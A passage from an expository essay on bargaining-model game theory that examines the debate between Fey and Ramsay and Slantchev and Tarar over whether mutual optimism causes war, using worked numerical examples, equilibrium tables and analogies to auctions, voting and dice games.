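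A now has a reason to stand firm. It gains e with probability 1 − q. With probability q it ends up in a war and loses L, the difference between its share of the settlement and its payoff from war in state 2, which is 0.30. Standing firm pays if

(1 − q)e > qL, or q < e/(L + e).

With these numbers the threshold is 0.05/0.35, or 1/7.

| q | Expected gain from standing firm | Expected loss | A's choice | Chance of war |
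|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.015 | stand firm | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.030 | stand firm | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.060 | negotiate | none |

Below the threshold, this is the only equilibrium. War breaks out whenever the true state is 2, and A then wishes it had negotiated. A is willing to take this risk because the extra 0.05 is available only in the state where there is no war.

In Fey and Ramsay's Prisoner's Dilemma, rewards for standing firm caused a war without any uncertainty. In the appendix's game, the war depends on A's uncertainty as well as the reward. If A knew the state, it would stand firm in state 1 and negotiate in state 2, and there would be no war in either.

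Any reward e above zero, however small, makes war possible, so the theorem's prediction of no war fails. But the chance of war must stay below e/(L + e), which grows only gradually with the reward. With a reward of 0.01, A stands firm only if q is below 1/31, or about 3%. The reward in this example must also be less than 0.10, because otherwise B would fight in state 1 too, so the chance of war is always below 1/4.

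It is also doubtful that A is optimistic. A prefers the settlement to war in both states. With q at 0.10, its naive expectation from war is 0.38, compared with 0.50 from peace. A stands firm because it is confident that B will back down, and Slantchev and Tarar count that confidence as optimism. If optimism means expecting more from war than from the settlement, only B is optimistic. Even B's optimism is questionable. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) object to a similar model because a side that knows the true odds cannot be optimistic about them.

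A would be optimistic in the stricter sense if it won 90% of the time in state 1, as in the earlier version. But the threshold would still be 1/7, because A's war payoff in state 1 does not appear in the formula. A's choice depends on how likely B is to yield, and it doesn't matter how well A would do in a war against a B that yields. The same is true in the game without the reward.

### Hiding strength and showing it

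Slantchev and Tarar's last argument against borrowing from the theory of trade is that governments in a crisis want to give the opposite impression from traders. A trader with good private information wants to seem weak, so that the other party will take the bet. A trader with bad information has no reason to pretend otherwise, since he gains nothing by getting a losing bet accepted. In a crisis, a strong government wants its opponent to know that it is strong, because the opponent may then give it what it wants without a war. A weak government wants to be mistaken for a strong one for the same reason.

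They illustrate the difference with a handshake. Suppose a trade goes ahead only if two traders shake hands. Holding out a hand risks having it grasped, so only a trader with good information will do it. As the hands approach each other, each trader can see that the other is confident, and both withdraw. The reasoning is the same as in the dice game, but it happens more slowly.

Suppose war starts only if both governments agree to fight. A weak government may still say it is willing, in the hope that its opponent will offer concessions to avoid a war. Stated willingness therefore no longer distinguishes the strong from the weak. To find out which it is facing, the opponent has to start showing that it is willing to fight too, so that a bluffer will fear an actual war and back down. The two sides are then playing chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes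 the other will swerve. They can still learn about each other, but only by risking a war that both would like to avoid.

The contrast depends on the same rule as the small reward does. In the dice game, a player who refuses pays nothing, so Alice gains nothing by agreeing when she holds a 1. If a player who refused had to pay a small sum to one who agreed, she might agree while holding a 1 in the hope that Bob would refuse, and he would learn less from her agreement. Bluffing makes sense only when the side that backs down loses something and its opponent gains it. Real crises are often like that, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the theorem applies to them than the tiny reward in the appendix is.

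Slantchev and Tarar's argument does not support their further claim that Aumann's result about agreeing to disagree evidently has no implications for mutual optimism. If weak governments sometimes bluff, a threat is poorer evidence of strength than a trader's acceptance is, but a rational opponent should still take the threat into account.

### A test condition or a description

Fey and Ramsay anticipated the objection that their games are unrealistic. They reply that the games are meant to test an explanation, not to describe real conflicts. On this defence, a game can let either side impose peace even though a real government cannot, just as an experiment can use a vacuum chamber even though the atmosphere contains air.

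They do not keep to the defence throughout their 2007 article. They also say that if one country stands firm "in practice", the other can stop the war by starting to bargain, and that a state can continue negotiating at any moment before war begins. Those are claims about the world, and Slantchev and Tarar have good grounds for doubting them. The advice to look elsewhere for the causes of war is also a claim about the world. A historian cannot use a result about countries that can always hold on to a favourable settlement to judge whether optimism contributed to a war between countries that could not.

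The theorem does rule out one simple claim, that two rational sides will fight merely because each, on its own information, prefers war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that they could not find anyone in the literature who had made this claim. They think that in the serious versions of the explanation, optimism leads governments to make demands and take risks that sometimes end in war. But Blainey had written that war needs the consent of at least two nations, so Fey and Ramsay did not entirely invent the version they tested.

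In later work, Fey and Ramsay dropped the assumption that either side can impose peace. Their 2011 paper lets either side start a war if it dislikes the peaceful alternative, which they describe as perhaps more substantively compelling, and they state that in their 2019 analysis both sides must agree to settle. They still reject mutual optimism as a full explanation of war, but without relying on their earlier assumption.

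### What needs whose consent

Slantchev and Tarar agree with Fey and Ramsay that if one side could simply impose war on the other, mutual optimism would explain nothing. They maintain that war is a mutual act in the models they defend, in which A makes an offer and B accepts it or fights. Their rejoinder is sometimes wrongly summarized as the claim that war, unlike a trade, needs no consent, so neither side can learn from the other's acceptance.

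Their sense of "mutual" is weaker than the one in the theorem. B can guarantee peace by accepting whatever A offers. A can guarantee it, at least against a rational opponent, by offering more than even the strongest B could expect from war. If war occurs, A must have knowingly risked it by offering less, and B must have refused. But A cannot prevent war with a B that refuses every offer. A also has to make concessions to guarantee peace, whereas in the 2007 games it could have peace on the existing terms. The appendix acknowledges that war is consensual only in a "very limited sense".

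| Model | What a side that wants peace can do | What a side that wants war can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fey and Ramsay's 2007 games | Choose the settlement, which the other side cannot refuse | Nothing, unless the other side also stands firm |
| Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model | Offer terms that the other side prefers to war, or accept the terms on offer | Refuse the offer, or make one that the other side is sure to refuse |
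| Fey and Ramsay's later games with a fixed settlement | Nothing, if the other side chooses war | Start the war |

The one-sentence rejoinder therefore combines two claims. The first is that neither side can impose a peace that its opponent likes less than war. Slantchev and Tarar accept this claim, and it is hard to dispute. The second is that either side can start a war whatever its opponent does, so neither has anything to learn from the other's choice. Slantchev and Tarar do not accept this claim, because they think the sides do learn, though they lose something by doing so.

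The first claim would not be enough to save the mutual optimism explanation either. The appendix also covers the case where A can neither impose the settlement nor change its terms. War then breaks out in every state in which B is dissatisfied. With a settlement of 4/5 and 1/5, war would be certain, even though both sides know the odds exactly and A wants peace. Slantchev and Tarar themselves say that a war is not due to mutual optimism if one side expects a great deal from fighting and the other is not free to make concessions. A's optimism matters only if A could secure peace by making concessions but offers too little because it is optimistic.

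## Does mutual optimism cause war when one side makes an offer and the other may refuse it?

Slantchev and Tarar make their own case for the mutual optimism explanation with a model in which A can always secure peace by making concessions, but may prefer to risk war. A proposes a division of the prize. They divide it that way if B accepts and fight if B refuses. Game theorists call this a take-it-or-leave-it offer or an ultimatum. Slantchev and Tarar call the game "the standard model" because political scientists widely use versions of it.

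### How much to offer

Suppose B will fight unless A gives it more than it has now. B has a 0.7 chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 0.3 chance if it is weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that B is strong with probability q.

When B is strong, it expects 0.6 from war and accepts any share of at least that much. When B is weak, it accepts 0.2 or more. If A knew B's strength, it would offer the smallest share B would accept, and there would be no war.

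Since A doesn't know, it has two sensible choices. It can offer 0.6, which B accepts in either case, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2. It then keeps 0.8 if B is weak, but if B is strong it has to fight a war that is worth only 0.2 to it. An offer between 0.2 and 0.6 would concede more to a weak B and still not satisfy a strong one, and even a weak B would refuse less than 0.2. Compared with the generous offer, the low offer gains A 0.4 if B is weak and loses it 0.2 if B is strong. A therefore makes the low offer if

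(1 − q) × 0.4 > q × 0.2, or q < 2/3.

The general formula has the same two parts. Write pS and pW for B's chance of winning when it is strong and when it is weak. If B is weak, the generous offer gives it pS − pW more than it would have settled for. If B is strong, the low offer leads to a war that destroys cA + cB. B gets pS − cB whether it fights or accepts the generous offer, so the whole of that loss falls on A. A makes the low offer when q is below

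k = (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB).

This is the risk-return trade-off. A tougher offer brings A more if B accepts it, but B may refuse it and fight. With the numbers above, A's choices are as follows.

| q | A's average payoff from offering 0.2 | A's payoff from offering 0.6 | A offers | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 50% |
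| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.6 | none |

A takes this risk even though it makes the strategic inference used in the no-trade argument. When q is 0.5, A's naive estimate of its chance of winning is 0.5, which would make war worth 0.4. But A knows that B will refuse the low offer only if B is strong, so A values the war at 0.2. The same inference left Alice no reason to agree to the contest, because she gained nothing when Bob declined. A still has a reason to make the low offer, because a weak B will accept it and A will gain 0.4.

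### Who is optimistic when war breaks out?

Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when it is strong. They call A optimistic when it is confident enough that B is weak, and they put the dividing line at k. The outcomes are then:

| | B is pessimistic (weak) | B is optimistic (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| A is pessimistic (q above k) | Peace: A offers 0.6 and B accepts | Peace: A offers 0.6 and B accepts |
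| A is optimistic (q below k) | Peace: A offers 0.2 and B accepts | War: A offers 0.2 and B refuses |

Slantchev and Tarar conclude that mutual optimism is necessary and sufficient for war in this model, because war always occurs when both sides are optimistic and never occurs otherwise. They also use the table to dispute the claim in Fey and Ramsay's 2007 article that the no-war result applies to any game in which peace prevails without mutual optimism, since this game meets that condition and still has wars.

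War is still a mutual act in their weak sense, because A could have offered 0.6 and B could have accepted 0.2. They regard A's low offer as its way of standing firm. A never makes an offer that B is certain to refuse, because offering at least 0.2 always gives A some chance of a peace it prefers to war.

Slantchev and Tarar describe other risks that optimistic governments take. A government that thinks its opponent is overconfident may try to prove its own strength by taking steps that commit it to fight, or it may arm too lightly because it expects a weak opponent. They also acknowledge a limit to the risk-return trade-off. Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu had earlier found that when neither side has all the bargaining power, the game can have several equilibria, in some of which nobody takes this kind of risk.

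### Optimism after a refusal

Fey and Ramsay objected in 2007 that A is no longer optimistic when the war begins, because A learns from B's refusal that B is strong. This is true when B has only two possible types. Slantchev and Tarar therefore add a third type. In their example, war again costs each side 0.1.

| B's type | B's chance of winning | Least B will accept | War is worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
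| Weak | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Moderately strong | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Very strong | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Suppose the three types are equally likely. Offering 0.15 gives A about 0.47 on average, offering 0.40 gives it 0.45, and offering 0.65 gives it 0.35. A therefore offers 0.15, which only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, A knows that B is equally likely to be moderately or very strong. If A could then make one last offer, offering 0.40 would give it 0.375 on average and offering 0.65 would give it 0.35, so A would offer 0.40 and run a 50% risk of war.

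The example shows that a refusal may not persuade A to offer enough to be sure of peace, even though it makes A less optimistic. Before the refusal, A expected 0.40 from war and a very strong B expected 0.65. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division could have given both sides what they expected from fighting. After the refusal, A expects only 0.275, and both sides would prefer any division that gives B between 0.65 and 0.725 to war. A still gambles that B will accept a smaller share, but Fey and Ramsay dispute that this willingness to gamble is optimism about war.

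If B also refused 0.40, A would know that B was very strong. Slantchev and Tarar accept that some final refusal will always end A's optimism, but they reply, as they did about the hot line, that A learns from a refusal only because refusing carries a risk of war.

*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020) gives another reason why optimism might survive. A country may choose to attack because it has good information about the balance of power, or because it is highly resolved and will fight even if it expects to lose. Its opponent cannot tell which, so it cannot conclude from the country's eagerness to fight that the country has good information. Debs argues that Russian officials in 1914 lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war. When Russia mobilised, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. In Slantchev and Tarar's game,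 A would face the same difficulty if a weak B might have unusually low costs of war. Such a B could also refuse an offer of 0.2, so A could no longer conclude from a refusal that B was strong.

### Does the definition guarantee the result?

Fey and Ramsay replied to Slantchev and Tarar in two manuscripts, dated 2011 and 2016. Neither seems to have appeared in a journal. Fey and Ramsay reworked part of the 2011 manuscript for their 2019 paper, where they still cite the 2016 one as a working paper.

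Fey and Ramsay first object that the argument is circular. By construction, k is the value of q below which A makes an offer that might lead to war. If A counts as optimistic whenever q is below k, then of course there is a risk of war only when A is optimistic. They accept that it may be defensible to measure A's optimism by how likely B is to be weak, but they see no reason to draw the line at k except that it produces the desired result. In 2011, they had also objected that the definition treats the two sides differently, because B's optimism is about its prospects in war and A's is about the chance that B will accept A's offer.

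The charge of circularity is correct, but it leaves open whether optimism would still lead to war if we defined it independently. We could instead call optimism mutual when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, or when their expected payoffs from war add up to more than the whole prize, so that no division satisfies both. Fey and Ramsay take the second definition from Wittman and others. They need a definition like this because, once the sides can bargain, there is nearly always some settlement that a given side would prefer to war.

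In the example with chances of 0.3 and 0.7, A's naive estimate of its chance of winning is 0.7 − 0.4q, and war is worth 0.1 less than that. If B is strong, its chance is 0.7 and it expects 0.6 from war. The three definitions therefore give different answers:

| Mutual optimism means that | With a strong B, this holds when | War occurs when |
|---|---|---|
| A is confident enough to make the low offer | q is below 2/3 | q is below 2/3 |
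| The two chances of winning add up to more than 1 | q is below 1 | q is below 2/3 |
| The two war payoffs add up to more than the prize | q is below 1/2 | q is below 2/3 |

If B is weak, the two sides are not mutually optimistic under any of the three definitions, and there is no war. So inconsistent estimates of victory are necessary for war in this model but do not guarantee it. Incompatible war payoffs do guarantee war, but war can also occur without them. For instance, when q is 0.6, A expects 0.36 from war and could have 0.40 for certain by making the generous offer. A still offers 0.2, because there is a 40% chance that B will accept and leave A with 0.80.

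Incompatible war payoffs lead to war with a strong B for any values of the chances and costs, not only for these. The payoffs are incompatible when

(1 − q)(pS − pW) > cA + cB,

and A makes the low offer when

(1 − q)(pS − pW) > q(cA + cB).

Since q is less than 1, A makes the low offer whenever the payoffs are incompatible. Slantchev and Tarar could therefore have claimed, without circularity, that mutual optimism is sufficient for war in their model, but they could not have claimed that it is necessary.

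### More optimism, less war

Fey and Ramsay's next complaint is that the relationship between optimism and war runs the wrong way. Once A is willing to make the low offer, the chance of war equals q, the chance that B is strong. As A becomes more confident that B is weak, q falls, and so does the chance of war. In the table of A's choices, war is most likely when q is 0.6, where A is only just confident enough to take the risk, and the chance falls to 10% when A is very confident. (The 2016 manuscript describes the extreme case as q going to 1, but the argument requires q to go to 0.)

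The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that optimism prevents wars. In this model A's belief is correct on average, so q is both A's belief that B is strong and the true frequency of strong opponents. A very confident A fights fewer wars because it meets fewer strong opponents. If B is in fact strong, making A more confident can only turn peace into war. If B were instead strong half the time whatever A believed, the chance of war would be 50% when A's belief q was below 2/3 and zero when it was higher. Slantchev and Tarar cannot use this example within their own model because it gives up the common prior. But it shows that the complaint is about how often war happens across many crises, while their explanation is about what A's optimism does in a particular crisis.

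A more serious difficulty is that the risk-return trade-off can cause war without any optimism about victory. Suppose both sides know that each has an even chance of winning and that war costs A 0.1, but A does not know whether it costs B 0.1 or 0.4. B will accept a share of 0.4 if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high. If A offers 0.1 rather than 0.4, it gains 0.3 when B's cost is high and loses 0.2 when B's cost is low, so it takes the risk if the chance of a low cost is below 0.6. If the two costs are equally likely, war follows half the time, even though both sides agree on their chances of winning and would be better off with an even split than with war.

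Fearon's version of the model used uncertainty about costs, but Slantchev and Tarar say they chose uncertainty about strength because it is closer to Blainey's idea. Fey and Ramsay point out that if only costs are uncertain, some division always satisfies both sides, so mutual optimism in the usual sense cannot arise. This supports Fey and Ramsay's original view that the risk-return trade-off is a separate explanation for war. Slantchev and Tarar can still say that mutual optimism sometimes leads to war through this trade-off. In their example, A gambles because it underestimates B's strength, while in the example with uncertain costs, A gambles because it underestimates B's willingness to fight.

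### A small secret on A's side

Fey and Ramsay also object that only B has private information in this model. They hold that a side cannot be optimistic about odds it knows, so they conclude that the model applies only to unilateral optimism. By itself, this objection is mostly a dispute about words, because even a country that knows everything can meet the formal definition of optimism in their 2011 manuscript. It is odd, however, that A has no private information. Everyone knows the value of q, so whether A is optimistic in Slantchev and Tarar's sense is common knowledge from the start.

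To show that the omission matters, Fey and Ramsay give A a small secret. With a small probability, A is slightly stronger than usual. (They also allow A to be slightly weaker, and the argument is similar.) They prove that, however small the secret is, war can occur without mutual optimism, even as Slantchev and Tarar define it.

The proof needs a rule for how B interprets an unexpected demand. Without one, B could hold almost any belief after such a demand, and the game would have very many equilibria. Fey and Ramsay use a standard rule called D1, under which B attributes an unexpected demand to the type of A that has the most to gain from making it. In this game, that means B does not take a surprisingly tough demand as a sign of weakness.

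Suppose there is a 1% chance that A is the stronger type, whose probability of winning against any opponent is 0.01 higher than the weaker type's. Assume, for contradiction, that a weak B always accepts A's offer and a strong B always refuses it.

Both types of A must then demand the same share. If they demanded different shares, a weak B would accept both demands and a strong B would refuse both, so the type asking for less could do better by asking for more.

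An ordinary A could demand 0.80 from a weak B, as before, while a stronger A could demand 0.81 if B knew its type. If both types demand 0.80, either can raise its demand to 0.805, and B will attribute the increase to the stronger type. A weak B expects only 0.19 from fighting that type, so it accepts the remaining 0.195. Either type can raise any common demand below 0.81 in this way. But if both types demand 0.81, a weak B is left with 0.19. It is almost certainly facing an ordinary A, so it expects nearly 0.20 from war and refuses. No common demand works, so the assumption must be false, and a weak B must sometimes fight.

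Fey and Ramsay conclude that Slantchev and Tarar's result holds only when A has no private information at all. But they also report that the chance of a weak B fighting falls to zero as A's private information shrinks. In one equilibrium with these numbers, an ordinary A demands 0.80, which a weak B always accepts, and the stronger A demands 0.81, which a weak B refuses one time in 21. That is just often enough to deter an ordinary A from demanding 0.81 too. Since A is the stronger type only 1% of the time, a weak B fights in about one crisis in 2,100. If half of all opponents are strong, about one war in 2,100 involves a weak B. The proof therefore refutes the "if and only if" claim but gives little reason to reject the model as an approximation, although Fey and Ramsay say that we cannot interpret it as one.

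### When both sides have important secrets

Fey and Ramsay's better argument uses games in which each side is seriously uncertain about the other. In the first, each side is equally likely to be weak or strong. Two sides of the same strength have even chances of winning a war, and a strong side has a better chance than a weak one, say 90%. Suppose also that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. On the simplest definition, optimism is mutual when both sides are strong.

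A strong B expects at least 0.45 from war, even against a strong A, so it will reject any offer that leaves A more than 0.55. A strong A can get 0.65 on average by demanding the whole prize and fighting B, whatever B's strength, so it has no reason to make an offer that a strong B would accept.

When A is weak, it could avoid war with a strong B only by revealing its weakness and settling for 0.15 at most. It does better by demanding just under 0.55. A weak B accepts this whatever it believes about A, because war is worth at most 0.45 to it. A strong B refuses, and war is then worth 0.05 to A. A's average payoff is about 0.30, twice the most it could get by settling with a strong B. A strong B therefore refuses A's offer in every equilibrium and sometimes fights a weak A, so war does not require both sides to be strong.

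The same example also applies to the definition based on chances of winning. A strong side's naive estimate of its chance of winning is 0.7 and a weak side's is 0.3, so the estimates add up to more than 1 only when both sides are strong. A weak A and a strong B still go to war, even though their estimates are consistent, adding up to exactly 1.

This is a sound counterexample to both definitions, but not to Slantchev and Tarar's. The weak A takes the risk because it has an even chance of meeting a weak B. Slantchev and Tarar's threshold k would be 0.8 against a B whose chance of winning is known to be either 0.5 or 0.9, so they would call this A optimistic. A's confidence about what B will accept matters more than its confidence about winning, a distinction Fey and Ramsay drew in 2011.

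In the second example, each side's strength, or type, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If A's type is a and B's is b, A wins a war with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/4. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Stronger types of A demand more, so B can work out A's type from its demand, and B accepts only if B is weak enough. The weakest A demands 0.40, and B accepts if its type is below 0.8. An A of type 0.95 demands about 0.81, and B accepts only if its type is below about 0.10.

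Fey and Ramsay use this example to show that inconsistent estimates of victory do not guarantee war. If A's type is 0.95 and B's is 0.075, their naive estimates are 61.3% and 39.4%, which add up to slightly more than 1, but B accepts A's demand. They also point to a large region in which the sides fight without mutual optimism of either kind. Their solution for A's demands makes it possible to calculate how often each case arises:

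| Condition | Share of all pairs of types | How often these pairs fight |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning add up to more than 1 | 50% | 99% |
| Chances of winning add up to 1 or less | 50% | 51% |
| War payoffs add up to more than the prize | 2% | 100% |
| War payoffs add up to the prize or less | 98% | 75% |

These figures support Fey and Ramsay's claim that mutual optimism is not necessary for war. If mutual optimism means that no division could satisfy both sides, it accounts for fewer than 3% of the wars in this example. But the figures do not support their stronger statement that mutual optimism and war "are not tightly connected". Pairs with inconsistent estimates fight nearly twice as often as other pairs, and only about 1% of them, such as 0.95 and 0.075, avoid war.

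Fey and Ramsay then prove a general result for games in which the two sides draw their types from the same distribution and a side's chance of winning depends only on the two types, not on which side makes the offer. In every equilibrium of these games that satisfies D1, incompatible war payoffs are either not necessary or not sufficient for war.

The first step of the proof is to show that every type of A, except possibly the weakest, makes a demand that some types of B accept and others refuse. So the strongest type of A settles with at least one type of B, which we can call m. If those two are mutually optimistic, mutual optimism is not sufficient for war. If they are not, we can swap their roles, so that A is type m and B is the strongest type. They are still not mutually optimistic, because the definition treats the two sides alike. But type m makes a demand that some types of B refuse,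 always including the strongest, so the two fight. Mutual optimism is therefore not necessary for war.

The proof uses only one fact about mutual optimism, that exchanging the two sides' types does not change whether it is present. It would therefore also refute the claim that war occurs if and only if the two sides are equally strong, or the same claim about any other condition that ignores who makes the offer. Who makes the offer affects whether there is a war in this game, so no condition that ignores it can predict war perfectly. Such a condition could still describe an important cause of war.

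### War between pessimists

Fey and Ramsay's most surprising result is that war remains possible even when both sides are almost wholly pessimistic. Suppose war would be so costly for A that every type of A would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Nearly every type of B would too, but a few of its strongest types expect to gain something from war, however little. They prove that every equilibrium that satisfies D1 then has some chance of war.

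To see why, suppose there is an equilibrium without war. All types of A must then make the same demand, since B accepts every demand made in this equilibrium and any type asking for less could switch to a larger one. If A asks for slightly more than this common demand, B will think that A is the strongest type. Fighting the strongest type is worth less to B than fighting an average one, so B still accepts. A therefore has a reason to raise any common demand that is less than the whole prize. But if A demands the whole prize, the few types of B that expect to gain from war refuse, so complete peace is possible only if every type of B would surrender everything.

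In a variation on this case, A's chance of winning is always close to zero, and every type of A knows this. A may still make demands that lead to war, as long as the strongest types of B expect to gain something by fighting.

Private information on one side alone does not have the same effect. In Slantchev and Tarar's game, A makes a safe offer whenever q is above k, and the two sides share the prize with no risk of war. When A also has private information, stronger types of A want to set themselves apart by demanding more, and slightly weaker types want to imitate them. Fey and Ramsay regard these incentives as the fundamental cause of war in these games. In their account, stronger types are more likely to fight than weaker ones, but a type can be stronger than the alternatives and still expect to do badly.

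Their theorem shows that war can occur even if A is not optimistic about it, but it does not give the probability of war. They stress that A's cost of war, cA, can be arbitrarily large, but a simple calculation shows that the risk of war must become small as that cost grows. Let s be the smallest share that would satisfy the strongest B even if it were sure that A was the weakest type. A can guarantee itself 1 − s by offering slightly more than s. If a demand brings war with probability r, A's payoff from it is at most 1 − r × cA, because A can get no more than the whole prize and loses cA if there is war. A will therefore make the demand only if r is no greater than s/cA. If s is 0.05 and war would cost A twice the value of the prize, the chance of war is at most 2.5%, so an A this pessimistic about war will risk it only if it is almost certain that B will give in.

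## If either side can attack alone, what does the other side's restraint reveal?

In Slantchev and Tarar's model, only one side can start a war, by refusing the other's offer. Suppose instead that a settlement is in place, nobody makes offers, and either side can attack if it would rather fight. The no-trade argument seems not to apply here, because a government that can attack alone doesn't need the other side's agreement, so there is no agreement for it to learn from.

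Fey and Ramsay answered this question in 2011 and again in their 2019 paper. If B attacks, there will be a war whatever A does. A's choice matters only if B holds back, so A should ask how it would fare against the types of B that hold back. A can reason this way without first seeing B's choice.

Write s for A's share of the settlement and w for what war is worth to A, which depends on B's type. If A attacks, its average payoff is

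P(B attacks) × E[w | B attacks] + P(B holds back) × E[w | B holds back].

If A holds back, it gets

P(B attacks) × E[w | B attacks] + P(B holds back) × s.

The wars that B starts appear in both lines and cancel. What A gains by attacking is therefore

P(B holds back) × (E[w | B holds back] − s).

When war needs mutual consent, the terms for a B that settles cancel, so A considers only a B that wants to fight. When either side can attack alone, the terms for a B that attacks cancel instead, and A should consider only a B that holds back. A's naive estimate averages over both kinds of opponent. If the stronger types of B are the ones that attack, a B that holds back is weaker than average, and A's prospects against it are better than the naive estimate suggests. This can make A more willing to attack, although the same inference made Alice more cautious.

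In Slantchev and Tarar's handshake example, a weak government might hold out its hand as a bluff. Fey and Ramsay note that neither side can show toughness by deciding to settle, because the settlement takes effect only if both sides hold back. A weak side that wanted to look strong would have to start the war.

Sometimes A has nothing to learn from B's restraint. Suppose both sides know that A would win 60% of the time and that war would cost A 0.05, and the only secret is how much war would cost B. With an even split, A gains 0.05 by attacking any B that holds back, so it attacks whatever it believes about B's costs. Restraint is informative only when B's secret affects who would win. A can also ignore the case in which B attacks only if war is worth the same to A whoever starts it. If striking first improved A's odds, A would have a reason to attack even an opponent that was about to attack,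 so its choice would matter whether or not B held back.

### Bidders and voters

Economists know this kind of reasoning from auctions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, describe companies bidding for an oil lease whose value none of them knows exactly. Suppose three companies privately estimate it at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million, and the average is correct. If each bids its own estimate, the third company wins and overpays by $20 million, which is known as the winner's curse. A company's bid matters only if it is the highest, in which case every other company has a lower estimate. A company can avoid the curse by working out what the lease would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and bidding less.

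Feddersen and Pesendorfer found a counterpart in elections. Voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is worth having only if it is cheap, and there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost for certain, but nobody knows how many do. If all the other uninformed voters support the status quo, an uninformed voter should vote for the alternative, even though it is probably expensive. Her vote can decide the result only if somebody else has voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know that it is cheap would do so.

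Voting for the alternative doesn't work as a general rule either, because if every uninformed voter did it, each would want to switch back. An uninformed voter should instead abstain, even though she is 90% sure which option is better and voting takes her no effort. If the other uninformed voters abstain too, her vote can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then it can only cancel that voter's correct vote. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports experiments in which voters adjusted for this effect, though not completely.

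Fey and Ramsay compare their argument to both curses, but the direction of the correction differs by case. A naive bidder is too bold because it overlooks that winning is bad news about the lease, whereas a naive government that can attack alone will often be too timid, because it counts wars against strong opponents as a reason for restraint when those opponents would attack it anyway.

### The dice game when either player can force the contest

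A variant of the dice game shows how powerful this inference can be. It changes one of the rules Fey and Ramsay used, and the calculation is not theirs. Alice and Bob still choose simultaneously, with the same payoffs (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and the same small cost, but the contest now takes place if either of them wants it.

Alice's choice matters only if Bob holds back. The table gives her average winnings in that case, before subtracting the cost, for each plan she might expect him to follow.

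| Rolls on which Bob holds back | Alice holds a 1 | Alice holds a 2 | Alice holds a 3 | Alice holds a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any roll | −5/6 | −1/2 | −1/6 | +1/6 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | −2/3 | 0 | +2/3 | +1 |
| 1 or 2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 only | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A naive Bob forces the contest with a 4 or more, so if he holds back, he has a 1, 2 or 3. A 3 beats two of those rolls and ties the third. Alice should therefore force the contest with a 3, although she would naively have held back with it, and Bob should do the same. Each side then holds back only with a 1 or a 2, which makes a 2 worth fighting with too. That leaves only a 1, and the process stops there because a 1 can at best tie with another 1 and lose the cost.

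So every roll of 2 or more forces the contest, and it takes place unless both players roll a 1.

| Who is naively optimistic | Pairs of rolls | Contests if both must agree | Contests if either can force one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Exactly one player | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Neither player | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| All pairs | 36 | 0 | 35 |

Of the 35 contests, both players are optimistic in only 9, and neither player is optimistic in 8. The dice and payoffs are the same in both versions of the game, so the whole difference comes from who can stop the contest.

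Alice fights with a 2 even though she expects to lose. If the cost is 0.10, she loses 0.60 on average by forcing the contest, but she would lose 0.75 on average by holding back, because Bob will still force the contest with anything from 2 to 6. Holding back avoids only the contest against a 1, which she would have won.

This version also has an equilibrium in which both players always fight. If each is certain that the other will force the contest, neither loses anything by forcing it too, even with a 1. But a 1 can never win, so a player who holds one does better to hold back if there is any chance that the other will. The equilibrium disappears if Alice announces first, because Bob would hold back with a 1 if he saw her hold back.

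No other equilibrium exists. If either player ever holds back, the other always holds back with a 1. Suppose the highest roll on which either player holds back were 2 or more. A player with that roll could never lose to an opponent who was holding back, and would win at least half the time, since the opponent is at least as likely to have a 1 as to have the same roll. An average gain of 1/2 exceeds the cost of fighting, so the player would do better to fight.

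The same proof works for any cost below 1/2. At a cost of 0.40, only a player who rolls a 5 or a 6 is naively optimistic. Both players are optimistic in 4 of the 36 cases, but a contest still occurs in 35 of the 36. Adding sides to the dice makes a contest even more likely. With two 100-sided dice, the players would avoid it once in 10,000 games.

### Less decisive advantages

Dice exaggerate the effect because a 2 always beats a 1, whereas a slightly stronger army has only slightly better odds. To see how much this matters, we use the odds from the earlier bargaining example, in which each side's type is a number between 0 and 1 and a side of type a beats a side of type b with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/4. We replace the bargaining with a fixed even split and let either side attack.

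Suppose that both sides hold back when their type is below some cutoff k. Opponents that hold back then have an average type of k/2, so a side of type a expects 1/2 + (a − k/2)/4 − c from war against them. This is more than 1/2 if a is above k/2 + 4c. A side at the cutoff must be indifferent, so k = k/2 + 4c, which gives k = 8c. The results below leave out the equilibrium in which everyone attacks.

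| Cost of war to each side | Types that are naively optimistic | Types that attack | Chance of war | War with both sides optimistic | War with one side optimistic | War with neither optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.70 | above 0.40 | 84% | 9% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.10 | above 0.90 | above 0.80 | 36% | 1% | 18% | 17% |
| 0.12 | above 0.98 | above 0.96 | 8% | under 0.1% | 4% | 4% |

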